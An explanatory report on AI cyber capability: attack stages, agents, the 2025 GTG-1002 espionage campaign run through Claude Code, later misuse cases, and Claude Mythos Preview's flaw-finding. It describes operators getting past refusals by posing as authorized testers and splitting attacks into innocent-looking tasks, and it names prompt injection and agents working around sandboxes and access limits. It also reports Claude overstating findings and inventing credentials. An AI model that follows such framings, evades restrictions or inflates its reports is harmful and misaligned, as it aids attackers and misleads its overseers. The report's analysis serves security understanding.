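# Cybersecurity risks from increasingly capable AI systems and how developers anticipate them

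## What cyber capability is and how it can cause harm

An AI system's cyber capability is its skill at computer security work, which includes finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them and moving through a network, as well as repairing flaws and detecting intruders. The systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and computer code and can then write more of both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers build them mainly as general assistants and programmers, and the models acquire security skills in the process. Developers now try to estimate, before they release a model, how much damage it could do to other people's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that even developers often find it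 hard to predict how a model will acquire new abilities.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

The software in a shed's electronic lock might contain a mistake that opens the door without a code when someone holds down two particular keys at once. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Holding down the two keys is an exploit, a working piece of code or procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. While the lock's maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can write a corrected program, called a patch, and send it to the owners.

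A single flaw in widely used software can expose every computer that runs it. A patch protects only the computers on which it is installed, and publishing the patch reveals to everyone else that there was a flaw. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguishes "commodity" tools, which anyone can get online, from "bespoke" tools, which take specialist knowledge to build and often exploit a zero-day vulnerability. Once someone discovers a bespoke tool in use, it usually becomes a commodity tool, sometimes within a few days.

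NCSC counts programming mistakes, features that work as intended but that an attacker can misuse, and user errors as vulnerabilities. On a door lock, an emergency code for the fire brigade would be such a feature, and leaving the factory code unchanged would be a user error. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*, and several of them cover weaknesses that someone triggers by accident as well as on purpose. These broader definitions suit AI agents, which can use a weakness to gain access without anyone having intended them to.

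### The stages of an intrusion

Gaining access is only one part of a cyber attack, which the NCSC divides into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker collects information about the target and looks for weak points. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to exploit a vulnerability. In the breach stage, the attacker exploits it and gains some unauthorized access. In the final stage, called "affect", the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, such as copying documents, diverting payments or shutting a service down, and often also widens the access and secures a way back in. A persistent attacker repeats these stages, since access to one machine shows where the next weak point might be.

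Other models divide the same process into more stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin, with separate stages for preparing the malicious code, installing it and controlling it remotely. An end-to-end attack is an intrusion that runs through every stage, from first access to the attacker's final goal. An AI model could be excellent at finding flaws but unable to carry out an end-to-end attack, because it cannot find a way to the goal once inside. Because an attack has several stages, defenders who miss the breach still have several chances to stop what follows.

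### From a language model to an agent

A language model by itself only produces text. It can write a program, but a person has to run it and report any errors back to the model. In an agent, software called a scaffold does this instead. It runs the model's commands in a command line or web browser and returns the results as text. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the model reaches its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write in one attempt. The scaffold can also keep notes for the model, since a long job produces more material than it can hold at once, and can start more agents and divide the work among them.

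The main difficulty in an end-to-end attack is its length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. This calculation is too simple, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it shows why a small gain in reliability can make a large difference to end-to-end attacks. Researchers express this kind of progress as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

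In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that autonomous attacks were limited because agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and could not recover from simple errors. That list will date quickly, but it will remain true that none of these failings is specific to hacking. If a developer trains them away so that a model can spend a day on an ordinary software project, the model will no longer have them if it attempts an intrusion either.

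Coding skill carries over even more directly. A programmer hunting for a bug reads the code, works out what it should do, looks for an input that makes it do something else, runs the program and studies the result. Someone hunting for a vulnerability does all of this and also asks whether the odd behaviour gives an outsider access they should not have. Writing an exploit is programming too, but the target system was not designed to support it. Bengio and colleagues add that models are especially capable at finding flaws in publicly available code because of the large datasets they were trained on.

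The same capabilities also serve defence. The owner of the lock company can use the same model to find the mistake in the lock's program first and send out a patch, so a model that refused every question about security would also fail the people trying to fix flaws. But attackers will probably benefit more in the near term, according to experts in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation by the US science academies. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI can readily reduce the steps and time it takes to find flaws, write exploits and deceive people. Defenders have to protect everything, and much of their work consists of checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches without breaking what already runs. Over a longer period, the experts think defenders may gain the advantage, because they can see into their own systems and have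 an AI search them continuously. These are expert judgements, and the National Academies note that there is no widely accepted method for measuring how well AI systems perform either offensive or defensive work.

### Three routes to harm

A model with strong cyber capability can cause harm if a person misuses it, if someone steals or copies it, or if the model itself acts without authorization.

Misuse is the most familiar way that cyber capability causes harm. A criminal or an intelligence service asks the model for help with one stage of an attack, or gives the whole job to an agent. Because the developer is still running the model, it can train the model to refuse, screen requests and answers with classifiers, monitor accounts, and restrict the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users. These safeguards are hard to apply because a security tester with permission and an attacker without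 it may type exactly the same request.

Theft removes most of those safeguards. Thieves want the model weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement or monitoring. (Distillation, which means training another model on the original's outputs, copies some of its abilities without the weights.) Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and Bengio and colleagues observe that attackers who use such open-weight models can work entirely offline, outside any oversight. A theft may do no visible damage at first. The harm depends on how the thief uses the copy, possibly months later, and by then it may be hard to trace back to the theft.

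The remaining route to harm does not require anyone to intend it. An agent has a legitimate task, meets an obstacle, and gets past it by means that neither its user nor its developer permitted. Persistence in the face of errors makes an agent useful for programming, but the agent may treat an access restriction as another error to work around. Developers commonly run agents in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access to files and the internet. But the sandbox is also software and can have vulnerabilities, which a more capable agent is more likely to find. The National Academies stress that generative AI offers no clear guarantees about behaviour, because its outputs are probabilistic and even expert users cannot always predict them. When the system can act, an error can spread through whatever the agent has access to, rather than only producing a wrong answer.

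The routes can overlap. In a technique called prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that someone else's agent will read, which can make an authorized agent take unauthorized actions. This is misuse by someone other than the model's user, so safeguards that screen only for suspicious customers would miss it.

### Capability, uplift and risk

Discussions of AI and hacking often confuse three quantities. The first is capability, which is what a model can do in a test and how well it does it under that test's conditions. Testers may give the model puzzles with a hidden answer, or put it in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks. The result depends partly on elicitation, the testers' efforts to bring out the model's best performance. A poor scaffold or a small token budget makes the result too low, and Bengio and colleagues report that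 outsiders have used better scaffolding to get better performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown. Results can also be too high if the model saw the test questions in training, or if the test supplies source code that a real attacker would never see.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. An uplift study gives one group access to the model and another group only other tools, such as the internet, and compares their results. The results depend on who is in the groups, since an expert may mostly gain speed, while a novice may become able to do things that were previously out of reach. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. In the past, according to Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University,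 a co-author of the National Academies consultation, "you had to be a pretty sophisticated attacker to launch a sophisticated attack" (ASU News, *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026).

Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring uplift by how much a model reduces the time, effort and expertise an attack requires. They assemble a set of typical attacks, estimate what each stage demands of an attacker, and then test how much a model reduces those demands. The bottleneck stages matter most. In an invented example, an attack needs 100 days of work, of which 10 go on surveying the target, 60 on finding a usable flaw and 30 on everything else. A model that makes the survey ten times faster saves 9 days, while the same speedup in finding flaws saves 54. A high score on a stage that already took little work may therefore matter much less than a modest score on a bottleneck.

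Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and most of what determines it lies outside the model. The NCSC breaks it down into the attacker's capabilities, the attacker's motivation and the opportunities that the target leaves open. A model that can find a software vulnerability is equally capable whether or not anyone wants to exploit it, whether the developer offers the model to everyone or only to a few security professionals, and whether or not the target has installed a patch. Each of these factors affects the risk, which can rise while capability stays the same, for instance when a developer relaxes its access limits or someone steals the model's weights.

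This is why a test score cannot settle how dangerous a model is. Attack statistics do not settle it either. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI. They also found that several kinds of attack are increasing, but did not determine how much of the increase was due to AI, since better detection or some unrelated change could produce the same figures. Equally, the lack of a proven effect does not prove that AI has had none.

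### Unanticipated failures and thresholds

An unanticipated failure is harm, or a near miss, from an ability or behaviour that the developer did not predict or did not guard against. The ability may be greater or appear sooner than predicted, or a person or the model itself may use a known ability in a way nobody planned for.

Underestimating how great an ability will be and underestimating how soon it will arrive are often the same mistake. If an ability doubles every six months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of four is also a year late. The two mistakes are separate when an ability appears suddenly instead of growing along a curve. Bengio and colleagues call this an emergent capability, one that arises unexpectedly in training and is hard to predict even with full knowledge of how the training works. The two mistakes also need different remedies. If an ability is greater than predicted,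 the protections may be too weak even if they are ready on time. If it arrives sooner than predicted, the right protections may be planned but not yet built.

A developer can forecast a model's abilities perfectly and still fail to foresee unplanned use, because it may misjudge the setting, such as who will have access, which tools the agent will have, or how well its containment will hold. Better capability tests would not help much with this. In all three forms, calling a failure unanticipated requires some record of what the developer expected beforehand. These records vary considerably in precision, and a developer that never wrote down a forecast can claim afterwards that it was not surprised.

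A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, that triggers stronger protections once a model reaches it. Developers set thresholds so that they can decide how to respond before they have a finished model and a release date. This only works if the developer recognizes that a model is approaching the threshold early enough to put the protections in place.

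## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Developers can also learn what their models can do from the people who misuse them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, and traced it to a spying operation against roughly 30 organizations. In its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", the company's label for people it catches abusing AI.

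The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins but did not name the victims. It believes this was the first documented case of an AI agent breaking into high-value targets to collect intelligence.

### How people and model divided the work

The operators built a scaffold that broke each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to several Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Claude therefore carried out parts of an attack without the context needed to identify it as one.

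The human operators chose the targets. The agents then surveyed several at once, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and, after a break-in, searched the network and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved each major escalation, deciding when to go from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to get further, and which data to take.

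Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace and volume of the requests, which at peak times numbered in the thousands and came several per second. In one of its two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results. People account for roughly 1% to 14% of the time in these examples. But those minutes include the decision to break in, so the share of time or effort is a poor measure of how much the operation depended on its operators.

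### Detection and response

The role-play hid the operation long enough for it to get started, but the sustained activity then triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days determining the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the very large amount of data involved. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

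Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets. It also found evidence that they had passed lasting access to other teams. Banning an account stops the attacker from using the model, but doesn't remove any access the attacker already has to a target's systems.

Anthropic had expected something of this kind. In August 2025, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, though people directed that operation much more closely. Anthropic's announcement of the GTG-1002 case said that its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that it was struck by how quickly those capabilities had appeared in use at scale. Their use by spies therefore came as something of a surprise. The extent of that surprise is hard to judge because the prediction Anthropic refers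 to in the report, that capabilities would "continue to evolve", gives neither a date nor a level.

### What the model changed

The clearest changes were in speed and scale. The agents worked on several targets in parallel, kept a separate record for each, and could resume after a break without a person reconstructing their progress. They also documented their work, which made it easier for one operator to take over from another.

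Anthropic concludes that attackers with the right setup can now use agents to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers, and that less experienced groups could potentially mount attacks of this size. The case supports the first claim better than the second. Anthropic describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and its operators knew enough to build the scaffold and judge which findings to act on. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is throughput uplift. Evidence of capability uplift would have to come from attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

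Most of the tools were open-source programs that security testers use every day, and the model did not supply new methods. The operators' own code mainly connected Claude to these tools.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time they had saved, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle for attackers than in most other jobs, because a false password results in one failed login. An attacker with 30 targets can tolerate many of those, though each one gives the defenders another chance to notice.

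### The dispute over the report

Some security researchers immediately called the report "made up" or overstated, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organizations can search for in their own networks. He also thought existing detection systems would probably catch the open-source tools, so defenders had no reason to change what they do.

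The missing indicators are a serious weakness because outsiders could have used them to compare the intrusions with the past work of known groups and perhaps to confirm some of the breaches. Readers therefore have to take the attribution to China on trust. SC Media noted that Anthropic claims "high confidence" in the attribution and argued that the method behind it needs scrutiny.

Anthropic and its critics agree that the tools were ordinary. Critics in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* said that the report only told security professionals what they already knew, that AI speeds up attacks. Anthropic finds the use of ordinary tools worrying because a method built from freely available parts can spread quickly. Beaumont may well be right that defenders who could detect these tools before can still detect them, but they may now have to do so more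 often.

The degree of autonomy caused the most argument, including in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Anthropic estimated the figure of 80 to 90% from logs it has not published. Some of the sceptics quoted by TechRadar suspected marketing, and Anthropic does have an interest, since it ends its report by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. SC Media pointed out that the figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission that people had to check the model's findings. It also put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, counting "a handful" as three to five of the 30 targets, and suggested that either the defences had worked or the approach had significant limitations. The success rate is not enough to tell which, because nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have breached without Claude.

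Anthropic's later publications answer these objections only in part. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study published by the company, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on their own risk scale. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk each used about as many. This supports the critics' point about ordinary methods and indicates that the novelty lay in how the scaffold linked the stages together. The evidence for that still comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) did include technical indicators for several other groups.

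### Misuse since then

GTG-1002 was far from typical of the attackers Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network. Most of these attackers used the model to prepare for an attack and did the work inside the target themselves.

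That may be changing, as the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify. Their scale gives extra weight to work inside live networks, so the ratings depend partly on their view of what is dangerous.

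The September 2026 report covers the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, several of which involved very few people. A single French-speaking hacktivist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected with a political movement. In Changsha, China, a small group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organizations. The group also searched continuously for zero-days, and one part of that search produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. Anthropic confirms only some of the group's discoveries as working flaws, and by this it means only that the group had tested them in its own lab.

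Criminals used agents mainly to work faster. Anthropic describes several operators it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another intrusion, an operator went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

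A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products recognized its malware. If they did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognized it. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognize an attacker's tools, because the attacker has to make new ones, and automation shortens that delay. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

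All these operators used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines of Claude. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. It also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, although the hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. Both can be true if "technique" means a general method of attack, since a familiar method can exploit a new flaw.

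More autonomous attacks were not reliably more harmful. In several of the most serious break-ins in the report, a person directed every step. By contrast, UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the recovered log of an agent that chose its own targets and launched exploits after a single human prompt. The targeted systems were configured according to ordinary good practice, which was enough to stop the agent.

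### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream published research on an intrusion into an Asian government by a system of cooperating AI agents. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan, and the Taiwanese government confirmed the next day that it had been attacked. The agents took over at least 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) puts the length of the operation at four days.

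Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the system could change its approach during the operation, correct its mistakes, and search published security research for methods that suited its target. Its operators used openly available models and agent software, including OpenClaw. Like GTG-1002, they got past the models' refusals by presenting the work as an authorized security test.

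Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gave a more restrained account. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry described a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents. Ynetnews translates the conventional part as "manual operations". This may not conflict with Dream's account, which also stressed how much careful human adjustment such a system needs before it works. But the ministry's wording is a reason to doubt headlines about a fully autonomous attack.

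Reports also differ on how far the attackers got. Lagonsin writes that the operation moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, and TechRadar writes that it hit them. In the passage CyberScoop quotes from its post, Dream says only that the attackers expanded the operation to these organizations and scanned them for weaknesses. Scanning is part of the survey stage and does not by itself mean that anyone got in.

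The ministry says that its monitoring unit detected the attacks in July and that warnings went out from July 20, but the Financial Times credited Dream with noticing them first. Neither the ministry nor Dream has named the attacker. Dream's researchers suspected a connection to China because the operators' internal messages were in simplified Chinese. The ministry said only that the attack came from overseas.

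### Uplift, and the part of it that investigators see

In its 2026 report, Anthropic looks at whether AI increased the speed, scale and depth of attackers' operations. The evidence is strongest for speed and scale, because agents handled many victims in parallel and finished break-ins within hours. But there is no comparison group, so any estimate of the effect's size depends on investigators' judgement of what the same people could have done without AI.

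The evidence that AI turns unskilled people into capable attackers is thinner. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", and one person breaking into 14 organizations is a striking example. But the students in Changsha were studying computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. A better example is the criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 report who had only basic coding skills and sold AI-generated ransomware. Unlike a well-designed uplift study, a misuse report generally can't separate what the model contributed from what the person already knew, because investigators seldom know what an attacker could do before using AI.

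The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Anthropic finds misuse through automated safeguards that flag suspicious activity, and through investigators who connect accounts and reconstruct what their users were doing. These methods can reveal an operation while the attacker is still preparing it, which a victim's own security team could hardly do. But they have large gaps. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so when an attacker divides a job between several developers' models, each developer sees only part of it. Some attackers also steal API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense, and their requests then appear to come from the keys' owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran an entire campaign this way for a month.

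When attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, investigators depend on victims or on the attackers' carelessness for evidence. Dream learned of the Taiwan operation from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files. The security company Hunt.io discovered a similar campaign against Thailand's finance ministry because the attackers had left hundreds of files, including their agent's logs, on a publicly accessible server, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. If they had secured the server, the ministry might still have noticed the intrusion but would have had much less evidence that an AI agent was involved.

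## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for unknown software flaws

Most of the attackers that Anthropic caught relied on familiar methods and ready-made tools. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about usually takes rarer skill and more time. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said could find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave the model to a group of organizations that maintain important software rather than releasing it to the public.

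### Automated searches before Mythos

Programmers automated part of this work long ago. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or damaged inputs and watches for crashes, which often reveal a mistake in how the program handles memory. A fuzzer pressing random keys on the shed's electronic lock would soon find a flaw that two keys trigger together. It would probably never find one that needs a particular sequence of twelve keys, because it doesn't analyze what the lock's program does with each key.

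DARPA, the US defence research agency, has run two contests for systems that find and repair software flaws. In its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, machines found, exploited and repaired flaws in specially written programs without human help. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, teams could combine language models with older tools to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Google's Big Sleep agent found a previously unknown memory flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024, so an AI system had already found a zero-day before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview concerned the number and severity of the zero-days it found, and how often it could turn them into working exploits.

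### How a model searches for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for software flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave an agent a short instruction to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, formed a hypothesis about where it might fail, and ran the program to test that hypothesis, repeating the process as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration.

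The researchers assigned each agent a different file so that the agents would not find the same flaw hundreds of times. They began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, such as those that process data from the internet. Another agent then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. For the operating system OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

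Confirmation matters because a language model can write a detailed and convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Such a report takes almost no effort to write, but the people who maintain the software may need hours to disprove it. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, are the easiest to confirm. A checking tool detects them as the program runs, so the agent can test its own guess. Carlini and colleagues sent 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. No such tool can recognize a missing permission check, because the program runs normally and someone has to know what its developers meant to allow.

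After confirming a flaw, the finder normally reports it privately to the maintainers, who have 90 days to write a patch before the details become public. If they finish sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it.

### Anthropic's claims in April 2026

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any computer running it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

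The larger jump was in writing exploits. In March 2026, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. They also ran their models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched projects.

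Anthropic did not train the model specifically for these skills. They came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, as one would expect if hacking is largely programming. The company's description of the limits of its best public model was accurate in March, but it did not apply to the model announced a month later.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a document. Altering the document changes the code, so once Anthropic publishes the document, readers can verify that it existed in April, though not that its contents are correct. Anthropic's other evidence was a review of 198 reports, in which outside experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the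 model 89% of the time.

### Project Glasswing

The early-access programme began on the same day. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names twelve partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to repair the most important software first. A general release of models this capable would have to wait for better safeguards.

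Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in June. On October 6, it announced that Glasswing members would move into an expanded programme for vetted security professionals, which also covers newer models. Restricted access began as an emergency measure and is becoming a regular way to offer a product.

Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical, the two most serious levels. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. XBOW, a security testing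 company, praised the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision" relative to the amount of text it used. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks.

Cloudflare and Mozilla were well placed to judge because they know their own code and have to deal with every false alarm. But Anthropic chose which of its partners' results to quote and gave few figures that outsiders could use to calculate an error rate.

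### One flaw in curl

Curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, is part of phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone else used the model to scan curl for him. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Three were false alarms about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs without security consequences, and almost all were real.

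Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier AI tools had. He still thinks AI tools are far better at finding security flaws than traditional code analyzers, and that any project that hasn't used one will probably find a great many problems when it does.

His result is compatible with Cloudflare's and Mozilla's because precision depends on how many flaws are left to find. Suppose a search finds every real flaw and raises four false alarms in any program of curl's size. If 100 real flaws remain, about 96% of its reports will be correct. If only one remains, 20% will be, as with curl, where one of the five reported vulnerabilities was real. Curl has only about 176,000 lines of code, and its developers have tested it intensively for years. In the eight to ten months before the scan, other AI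 tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes.

The kind of flaw also matters, because the three false alarms concerned what curl's developers intended, and a crash can't show that. The amount of effort may also have differed. Anthropic ran its agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times, and the big companies had their own staff and several weeks, whereas Stenberg received one report from an initial scan. Weak elicitation may have been a factor, but he doesn't describe how much work went into the scan.

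Finally, Stenberg judged how well the model finds flaws, while Anthropic's most striking results were about exploiting them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects scores from ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing whose development Anthropic supported. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, a later public model from Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview can therefore be a major advance in exploitation but only a modest one in finding flaws in a well-tested program.

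### The backlog of unrepaired flaws

Besides the partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The numbers in its May update fall at each stage of the process.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
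| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About 91% of the checked findings were real, but only 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic applies that 62% to all 6,202 and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws from this batch. The severity ratings were much less accurate here than in the April review of 198 reports.

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic explains that most maintainers were still early in their 90 days, and that it may have missed some unannounced patches. It also concedes that the work was overloading maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries, but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

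Anthropic updated its public list of disclosed flaws later in the summer. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, examined the list nearly five months after the launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reported that fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings of all severities had reached a maintainer. The list showed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, although Anthropic claimed 421 patches on its own dashboard. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

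Garrity takes the withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its findings are real. Comparing withdrawals with fixes is weaker evidence than it looks, because maintainers can reject a report much faster than they can fix a flaw, and nearly 2,100 reports had no outcome yet. His severity figures are a stronger criticism, because maintainers know which parts of their software an outsider can reach, and they rated flaws as serious much less often than the model did.

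Delaying reports also creates risk. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws independently, so can attackers, who could exploit a flaw during the months it waits for human review.

Anthropic's review is meant to spare maintainers, but many other people now send them AI-assisted reports. Curl receives more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Worthless AI-generated reports had earlier led the project to close its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. Since about March 2026, the reports have been long, detailed and mostly good, so the team has to take them seriously. For each one, somebody has to verify the claim, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, and draft a public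 advisory. Stenberg now spends almost all his working time on this and worries about his colleagues' health. Yet curl hasn't had a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

In a later batch of 45 reports, Stenberg and his team confirmed five vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be plain bugs. A finder could reasonably describe most of these reports as real, but only 11% identified the security problems a maintainer would be looking for.

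Companies that fix their own code can move faster than open-source maintainers. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of its release, using a publicly available model. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and Stenberg doesn't expect the companies that depend on curl to start paying for more help.

### Did early access help the defenders?

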